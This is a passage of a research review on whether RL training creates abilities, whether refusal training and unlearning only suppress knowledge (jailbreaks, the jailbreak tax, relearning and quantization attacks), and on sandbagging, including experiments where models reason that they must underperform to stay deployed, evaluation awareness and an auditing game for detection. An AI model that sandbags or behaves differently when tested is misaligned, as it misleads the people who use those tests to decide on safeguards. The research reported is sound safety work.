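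It is less obvious how random rewards could push the model in any direction, since GRPO's values average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 1% can rise to at most 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Common tokens can therefore rise more freely than rare ones, and the model increasingly favours the tokens it already tended to choose. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared and results varied by chance.

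*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. The other explanation is that random rewards benefit strong models in general. The evidence for this is that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. The paper leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when the open model OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on random text instead of problems, the outcome depended sharply on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

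The gains from random rewards don't generalise well beyond Qwen. In Shao and colleagues' tests, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse. Even with Qwen, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards also had a different effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose use of code rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words. The model still improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers without code. A large gain on an old benchmark with a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that training taught it anything, but the results with random rewards don't show that correct rewards teach nothing.

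### Problems the base model never solved

Researchers on the opposing side look for problems that the base model fails to solve however often it tries. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems, some from families that the base model never solved in many attempts. During training on such a family, the model's reward stayed near zero for a long time, then climbed abruptly until the model solved nearly every problem in the family. Because the problems are artificial, contamination is an unlikely explanation.

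This is consistent with the rule that training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, because that rule applies when the reward is only for complete success. Partial credit can reward a program that passes three of ten tests over one that passes none, and a series of such steps may lead to a full solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) favours a curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones. With either method, the people who design the training supply some of the help. Sun and colleagues say reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely".

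Another proposal is to train for longer, and the best-known example is a method called ProRL. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, supporters hold that a model given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time can find and reinforce new solutions. Yue and colleagues tested models from fairly ordinary training runs and left open whether models trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model.

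*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* provides evidence from outside the Qwen family. Its researchers trained OLMo3-7B only on puzzles, then measured pass@32 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on worked puzzle solutions added seven points, and ordinary reinforcement learning added another six but made the model less likely to propose hypotheses and backtrack. An extra reward for unusual correct answers restored some of this behaviour and added seven more points, bringing the score to 36%, up from 16% before training. However, these gains were measured at 32 tries, and some of the curves in Yue and colleagues' study crossed only at hundreds of tries.

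### Combining known skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that more reliable single steps can bring long solutions within reach. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 tries, and 256 tries would succeed only about 1% of the time. If training raises the probability per step to 0.95, the model solves the problem on 36% of single tries. Training has then improved steps the model already got right more often than not, and this is enough to turn near-certain failure on the whole problem into regular success.

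Even a model that performs each step reliably may not know how to combine the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. If g doubles the last letter of a word and f reverses the word, g turns "cat" into "catt" and f(g("cat")) is "ttac". Their model already knew the single functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught it to combine them, and this skill carried over to chains of more than two functions and to a different task. Supervised training on the same data had no such effect.

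Other experiments found less evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reward on two separate mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69% on each, almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings where the problem required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model's earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without those two-part chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the single parts. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

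The content of the reward training explains part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues included combined problems in the training, which *OMEGA* did not. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but that training on single skills might not be enough for the combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing mathematics problems joined together. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training and 40% after training on the original problems. *Select and Improve* doesn't fit this explanation, because its reward training included combinations. But its chains had at least three parts, and a model that had never combined anything may have produced too few correct answers to reinforce.

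How well a model learns to combine skills also depends on the structure of the combination. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and arrangements they hadn't seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) before deeply nested ones, and they continued to struggle with expressions nested to the right, such as 3 × (5 + (9 − 2)).

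### What decides the outcome

Two papers from 2026 suggest that both sides have observed real effects. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the total score. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve others. If a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems within 256 tries, and training adds six and loses ten, the score falls to 76 even though six problems are newly solvable.

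Chance can account for some of these newly solved problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 tries, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 tries without further training. A second experiment in the paper is less open to this objection because it compares total scores. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training had apparently focused too heavily on problems that the model could already solve.

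*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a reason for this. Training leaves the model's internal representations largely as they were, so the model relies on features it already has and improves mainly on easy problems. It can learn to solve hard ones, but it forgets how to solve some of the easy ones. In heavily trained subjects, the forgetting outweighs the gain and pass@k falls. On unfamiliar tasks the model forgets little, so pass@k can rise.

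Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities seems to depend mostly on how far the problem is beyond what the base model can already do. When the base model already solves a problem fairly often, reinforcement learning mainly makes success more reliable, and better sampling can achieve much of the same improvement. New abilities are more likely when the problem is slightly too hard but the model has the component skills, and partial credit, easier versions or an occasional success gives the training something to reinforce. The review also places the most promising cases near the edge of the model's competence. *OMEGA* found almost no progress on problems that need a strategy unlike anything the model produces. Even near the edge of competence, long practice on easy problems can cancel the gain.

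To find the full range of problems a model can solve, a tester should sample many answers from both the base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning, since each may solve problems that the other can't.

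## Do safety training and unlearning remove abilities or only suppress them?

Developers also train models to stop doing things. A chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but have been trained to refuse.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A developer can train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on requests about a forbidden topic, each paired with a refusal. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the refusals, and it can fall almost to zero without any change in the model's knowledge of the topic.

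A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, some reword or translate the request, and some add text that a search program has found. If the model gives a correct answer that isn't in the input and is too specific to guess, the answer must have come from the model's parameters. A refusing model is therefore much like the locked model in the first section, except that its developer doesn't know which phrases unlock it.

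### The jailbreak tax

A wrong answer from a jailbroken model is harder to interpret. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when a jailbreak gets past their refusals. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without refusals to compare it with. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on about 8,800 examples of refusing mathematics questions, after which it refused 95.5% of the school problems in GSM8K. For other versions, they used a standing instruction to refuse instead of fine-tuning, or biology questions instead of mathematics.

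They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the accuracy of the answers that got through with the original model's accuracy. If B is the original accuracy and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, the jailbreak tax is

tax = (B − J) / B.

The original model solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. When a standing instruction made the model refuse them, the most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91%, a relative drop that left accuracy at about 8%. That jailbreak uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request until the first one responds.

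Making the model refuse had not damaged its mathematical ability. A simple counter-instruction restored its full accuracy, and fine-tuning it on ordinary questions and answers lowered its accuracy only slightly. The loss must therefore have come from the rewriting, which may have garbled the problems or distracted the model from them. How often a jailbreak got past the refusal was also a poor predictor of how good the answers were.

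A tester who had only the rewriting jailbreak would have concluded that this model could hardly do school mathematics. If the subject were hazardous and there were no unrestricted version to compare with, the tester would have no way to discover the mistake. A weak answer from a jailbroken model is therefore poor evidence of inability, because the jailbreak may have disrupted an ability the model has.

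Nikolić and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy when they used Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs or drugs, which made the model refuse most of them. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and potions. Two jailbreaks got the model to answer more than 99% of the alarming versions, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the control.

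In their tests, the tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a different pattern in newer models. Across 28 jailbreaks tested on five Claude models, the tax was smaller for more capable models. Claude Opus 4.6, with the longest reasoning allowed, lost very little under nearly all of them. The study covers only one company's models and uses harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Even so, it undermines any safety argument that relies on jailbroken answers being bad, and the researchers advise against assuming a loss without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task.

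### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Jailbreaks show that an ability can survive safety training, but not what the training changed. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this in small models with tasks simple enough to trace. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter occurred in a string, and the letter was nearly always a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always occurred once more than a. Given a string with four a's and five b's, the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

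The model seems to have learned this shortcut. It counted b's correctly only in strings with the same pattern, and its accuracy at counting a's collapsed. When the researchers switched off between 5 and 15 neurons, it got better at counting a's and worse at the new task. A simple readout from the model's internal activations also still recovered the number of a's. Jain and colleagues use the term *wrapper* for a small change like this on top of an ability that is still there.

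The result depends on the strength of the fine-tuning. Most of it used a learning rate well below that of pretraining, as is common. In a related model, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut changed which letters the model attended to. Fine-tuning can therefore alter the underlying computation, but it can often succeed without doing so.

Jain and colleagues also trained models back towards the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. A fast recovery does not prove that the ability survived, because the task might just be easy to learn. In an experiment with simple children's stories, they therefore included a control model that had never learned to write plot twists. They trained the other models to write twists, then discouraged twists with further training. Finally, they trained all the models, including the control, to write twists. The table gives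 the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned on stories without them | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with added randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The last two models both started at 12%, but after 30 steps of retraining, the one that had once learned to write twists wrote them almost twice as often as the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, presumably because the training had taught it the skill by then. If an ability is gone, a model should need as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it. Comparing how quickly the models learn is therefore a more useful test than comparing their scores before retraining.

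### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge rather than train a model to withhold it. The developer supplies a *forget set*, representing what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, representing what it should keep. *K-Bench* (2026) divides unlearning methods into those that change the model's parameters and those that intervene only while it runs, for instance by corrupting the input or editing activations. The second kind can't remove anything from the parameters.

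One simple method that does change the parameters, gradient difference, minimises

L = L_retain − L_forget,

where the two terms are the model's losses on the two sets. The minus sign reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations in some layers towards a random direction when the model reads hazardous text and keeps them steady for other text. Either method can succeed on its own terms by suppressing the knowledge and leaving it in place.

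Experiments in 2024 suggested that unlearning usually suppresses abilities rather than removing them. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities of models edited with RMU. The examples can't have taught the models the missing material, because they were unrelated to it.

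Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on data loosely related to the forgotten subject. One model produced harmful knowledge about bioweapons after retraining on public medical articles, and another reproduced memorised text word for word after retraining on general encyclopedia text about the Harry Potter books. The second result is clearer evidence of suppression, because medical articles might teach some of the relevant biology, but an encyclopedia article is unlikely to contain long passages of a novel. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that harmless data revives forgotten content mainly because of its syntax, so a developer can't judge a dataset's risk by its topic alone.

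*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that unlearned knowledge can be recovered without retraining. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits, which people often do to make a model cheaper to run. In one example, it brought the knowledge an unlearned model retained back to about 89%. This happens because unlearning changes the parameters only slightly, to avoid harming other abilities. If it changes a parameter from 0.62 to 0.58, both values round to 0.6 at one decimal place, and the change disappears. Rounding adds no information about any subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

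*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related weakness in the unlearning method NPO. After NPO, a small shift in the parameters, of the kind that brief retraining causes, is enough to reverse the unlearning. One proposed remedy is to simulate the worst small shift an attacker could cause during unlearning, so that the result withstands any shift that small. This helps against brief retraining, but an attacker can train for longer.

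### Telling recovery from relearning

Retraining an unlearned model on the forbidden subject may teach it the subject again. EDL is one way to check for this. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by designing the retraining data so that it could not teach the model the test answers.

They chose facts that don't help anyone to work out one another. One of their datasets lists events of the twentieth century and the years in which they happened. Knowing that the Titanic sank in 1912 doesn't tell anyone whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The test has four steps:

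1. Apply an unlearning method to all the facts.
2. Split the facts at random into five groups, here of 157 each.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The 628 facts used for retraining contain almost no information about the fifth group. If accuracy on the fifth group recovers, the model must have kept that group's facts, and retraining must have undone a general tendency to suppress them.

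Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In one test, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the accuracy on the forgotten facts.

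The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. For gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing among four options would give at least 25%, so little knowledge seems to have remained. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning sit in shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, removal may look too easy in this test, just as recovery may have looked too easy in the tests with planted password locks.

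Retraining on some hidden facts can restore others even when the model isn't hiding the whole subject by one simple rule. Deeb and Roger showed this with a model that had to hide some birthdays while still reporting others. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so unlearning could not have removed the knowledge stored in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

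A high recovery rate on this test shows that the knowledge remained, but a low one doesn't prove that it is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model. The test also applies to separate facts and not to skills, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts where practising some doesn't help with the others.

Another difficulty is that some methods are designed to make retraining ineffective. Deeb and Roger tried their test on one of these and recovered the information after searching through many learning rates and training lengths. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a newer method, meant to stop a model from acquiring a forbidden ability later. It finds units in the network that respond when the model learns the subject and pushes their inputs far below zero, where a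 unit's output hardly changes with its input and little of the training signal passes through. A model protected this way might relearn slowly even if it still had the ability, as Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model did.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Evidence that a model lacks an ability is stronger when the model was never trained on the relevant material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their full pipeline first finds documents that contain at least two terms from a keyword list, then uses a small language model to select which of those to remove. A stricter version removes every document that the keyword search finds, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

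O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions from the WMDP benchmark, which stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the multiple-choice questions, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model never sees the options side by side, and the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no measurable loss.

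They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this substantially, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. One safeguard they compared, circuit breaking, was the technique behind the hardest locks in the earlier experiments, but it quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

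This is what one would expect if the knowledge is missing, since unrelated text can't restore it and text on the subject has to teach it. If even longer training succeeded, that would not be evidence of a latent ability, but it would still matter for safety. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The researchers expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, because making the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000.

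A much easier way to defeat the filtering is to supply the missing information. When the prompt included the summary of a relevant scientific paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well, because they could still read and reason about biology even though they lacked certain facts. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from using the summary, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text. The danger of this attack depends on who can find the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a web search turns it up, a person could use it without the model. A model might still help someone who couldn't follow the paper alone.

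Filtering also works better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but none to be rude or attempt a harmful request. They also tried adding documents with false information about the forbidden subject, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

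The filtered models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, so a more capable model might behave differently. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents removed the target ability with less damage to other abilities. The filtering became more effective as models grew, which gives some reason for optimism about larger models, and it also withstood adversarial fine-tuning. But the largest models tested had only about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers say that filtering should not be a developer's only safeguard. Their filter also removes text related to a dangerous subject, which is not quite the same as the text that makes a model good at it.

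### Copying a model without its hidden abilities

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, which takes a lot of compute to repeat. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get a similar result from a model that has already been trained. They first asked whether it would be enough to make the model's outputs match those of a perfectly unlearned one. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically.

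When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and copied the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three models had nearly the same outputs before this retraining, so a tester could not have used those outputs to identify which one still had a latent ability in Korean.

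The third model also suggests a remedy. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has already gone through unlearning, its outputs contain little of the forbidden ability, and a student that starts from random parameters has no other source for it. Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods, removing either Korean or multiplication and division. Over 500 steps, the students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results were weaker when the unlearning had gone badly. One such teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and had lost some of its ability to add.

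Training a student from nothing costs nearly as much computation as pretraining, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replaced its parameters θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. Larger values of α made the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. Two rival methods designed to resist retraining got markedly worse as the retraining went on to 500 steps.

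Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters and from abilities that are easy to separate. In a larger and more realistic test, on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, the method still slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by nearly 5% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. Their 500 steps can't be compared directly with the 10,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because the models, data and subjects differ.

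Another approach is to collect the hazardous knowledge in one part of the network and delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which text labelled as hazardous updates only a reserved set of parameters during pretraining, and the developer later erases those parameters. In a small experiment with stories in two languages, text that was missing its label also updated mostly the reserved parameters. The method may tolerate labelling mistakes that would let hazardous text through an ordinary filter.

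*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge after pretraining, in models that send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The developer trains new experts on hazardous text and can later remove them. The developer also trains the old experts on general text with the new ones switched off, and their hazardous knowledge is supposed to decay from lack of use. But the method freezes the attention layers and other parts that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain. Running Deeb and Roger's test after removing the new experts could reveal whether the old experts and shared layers still hold the facts.

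## Can a model hold back an ability during a test, and would the testers notice?

A model may score low on a test because its developer tried to remove an ability through unlearning, or because the low score serves a purpose, such as getting the model past a safety test. Researchers call the second case sandbagging. It may serve a person who wants the model to look harmless or, in principle, the model itself, if training has given it goals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could go into use with too few.

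A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, can get exactly the same score as a model whose ability the test failed to draw out, for example because the answer format was confusing. Unlike a confusing format, though, a sandbagging model might change its behavior in response to the tester's methods.

### Told, trained or unprompted

The term became common in AI research through a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the paper's basic experiment. The researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question, to tell the model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under control instructions. This shows that a model can underperform selectively when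 told to, but not that it would do so otherwise. An auditor who could read the system prompt would also find the instruction.

Training can also make a model hold back an ability, without leaving an instruction for testers to find. Password-locked models are the clearest evidence of this. They show what a dishonest developer could do, but not that ordinary training ever has this effect.

In other experiments, the prompt gives the model a reason to fail without telling it to. Summerfield and colleagues describe one in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research. It was also told that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without that instruction, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

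Summerfield and colleagues at AISI think research of this kind often lacks the controls needed to support strong claims. They compare it with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the animals to make the right signs. Similarly, a model trained to follow instructions might treat the sentence about the 50% limit as a hint about what the user wants.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. The model receives harmless data-analysis questions with a prompt that falsely presents them as a measure of its ability to falsify research. The prompt states that the model has answered ten correctly so far, that models with more than ten correct answers go through a procedure to remove their ability to sabotage research, and that it must score low on the current question to stay deployed. A wrong answer would be evidence that the model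 tends to sandbag in general, but it wouldn't prove that the model had sandbagged on any real test. However, this prompt comes even closer to an instruction to fail.

A model sandbags unprompted if it holds back an ability without an instruction, threat or special training that leads it to do so. Evidence on whether this happens comes mainly from developers' reports about their own models.

### Evaluation awareness

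If a model underperformed on a subject everywhere, its users wouldn't benefit from the ability either. To fail only on the test, it would have to distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which models were good at this when asked at the end of a conversation whether it was a test. But answering that question is easier than raising it unprompted, and a model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

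Anthropic looks for signs of evaluation awareness in what its models write. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's findings, Claude Mythos Preview remarked on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. The clear cases came mostly from extreme scenarios or from prompts that hinted at a test, for instance by telling the model it was being assessed for sandbagging. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded, but only modest effects on behaviour.

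Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations of this argument that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says that a person could instruct a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or the model could choose to do so itself, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. The article describes this deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as a possibility, but reports that Anthropic has already seen models recognise a test and behave differently.

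The argument that a model is too weak to deceive its testers is partly circular, because it relies in part on tests of that ability, and a model could sandbag on those too. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its February 2026 report, where it argued that its models had limited abilities for hidden reasoning and long software tasks, then asked whether sandbagging could have distorted the evidence. Outside scrutiny of the August report has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument using only the report itself in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

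Anthropic also checks test transcripts directly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's description of one check, in which a language model searched 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for sandbagging or refusals. According to thezvi, Anthropic does not assume that a model would always mention sandbagging in its reasoning, but thinks it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it. Thezvi objects that this could stop being true just when the danger becomes serious.

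### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging in models that gave no such hints. A red team of three or four people chose the tests and prepared five models, each either a sandbagger or benign. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given a password, which proved that it had the ability. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it was made from. The red team also gave some models of both kinds odd habits to mislead the investigators.

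A blue team of similar size then had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests on which they underperformed. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be benign. To win, it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and present evidence that a referee found clear enough. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

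| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

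The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The team's probabilities were likely more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confidence. After the first phase, it said that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because the results it found most suspicious came from a set of reasoning problems on which Oak was not sandbagging.

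The team spent much of the first phase reading the models' answers, with help from automated agents. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of the small Llama model it imitated, but much in the benign models did seem suspicious. One agent noted that Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% was almost exactly half and took this as a possible sign of an attempt to look unremarkable. The team also suspected Yew, a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, because they expected a model that appeared larger to perform better.

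Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising rises in the score. Many prompts helped benign models as much as sandbaggers, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

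The most successful method in the first phase was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The team trained each probe on activations recorded while the model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest character, then applied it during the tests. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tests, and later analysis showed they were lower when the model had its password. But double negatives also set off the probes, causing false alarms for Baobab, and the probe for Oak didn't work properly. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Niyigaba and colleagues cite other work in which probes varied from model to model and generalised poorly between kinds of deception.

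In the second phase, the team relied mainly on training a model repeatedly on a single correct solution that a Claude model had written for a problem from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, above the level it had reached with its password, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Yew or on Oak's hacking tasks. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a hacking solution after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

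Benign models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. In tic-tac-toe, most models came close to a perfect score after training on one game, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. Even Oak's 35-point gain was ambiguous. Its password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock.

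Training the models on one test and measuring their performance on another revealed that Cedar, which underperformed broadly, was holding back, but it did not expose Oak. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise any scores and often lowered them.

Removing sandbagging proved easier than detecting it. A detector has to avoid flagging benign models, whereas a developer who only wants an accurate score can train every model on a correct example and accept any improvement. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training for now. Detection is still necessary, because developers need to know if their training produces models that sandbag.

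The game was small, with one blue team and two sandbaggers made from the same original model. It may also have been harder than a real audit, because the red team had trained the underperformance directly into the models, which therefore never had to work out in writing when and how to fail. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, one sandbagger made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it without accusing any benign model. Detectors can also fail against models trained specifically to defeat them, a possibility that *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) examines.

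### Adding noise to the parameters

Another proposed test adds small random numbers to a model's parameters. This usually makes a model worse. If a model is sandbagging, however, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it damages the ability itself, so the score may rise. The tester tries several amounts of noise and calculates an improvement ratio,

ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise).

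A ratio well above one is supposed to indicate sandbagging. The test doesn't require correct answers to train on or knowledge of how the model hides its ability. Taylor and colleagues credit it to Tice and colleagues (2024), who found that noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models but tended to lower those of benign ones.

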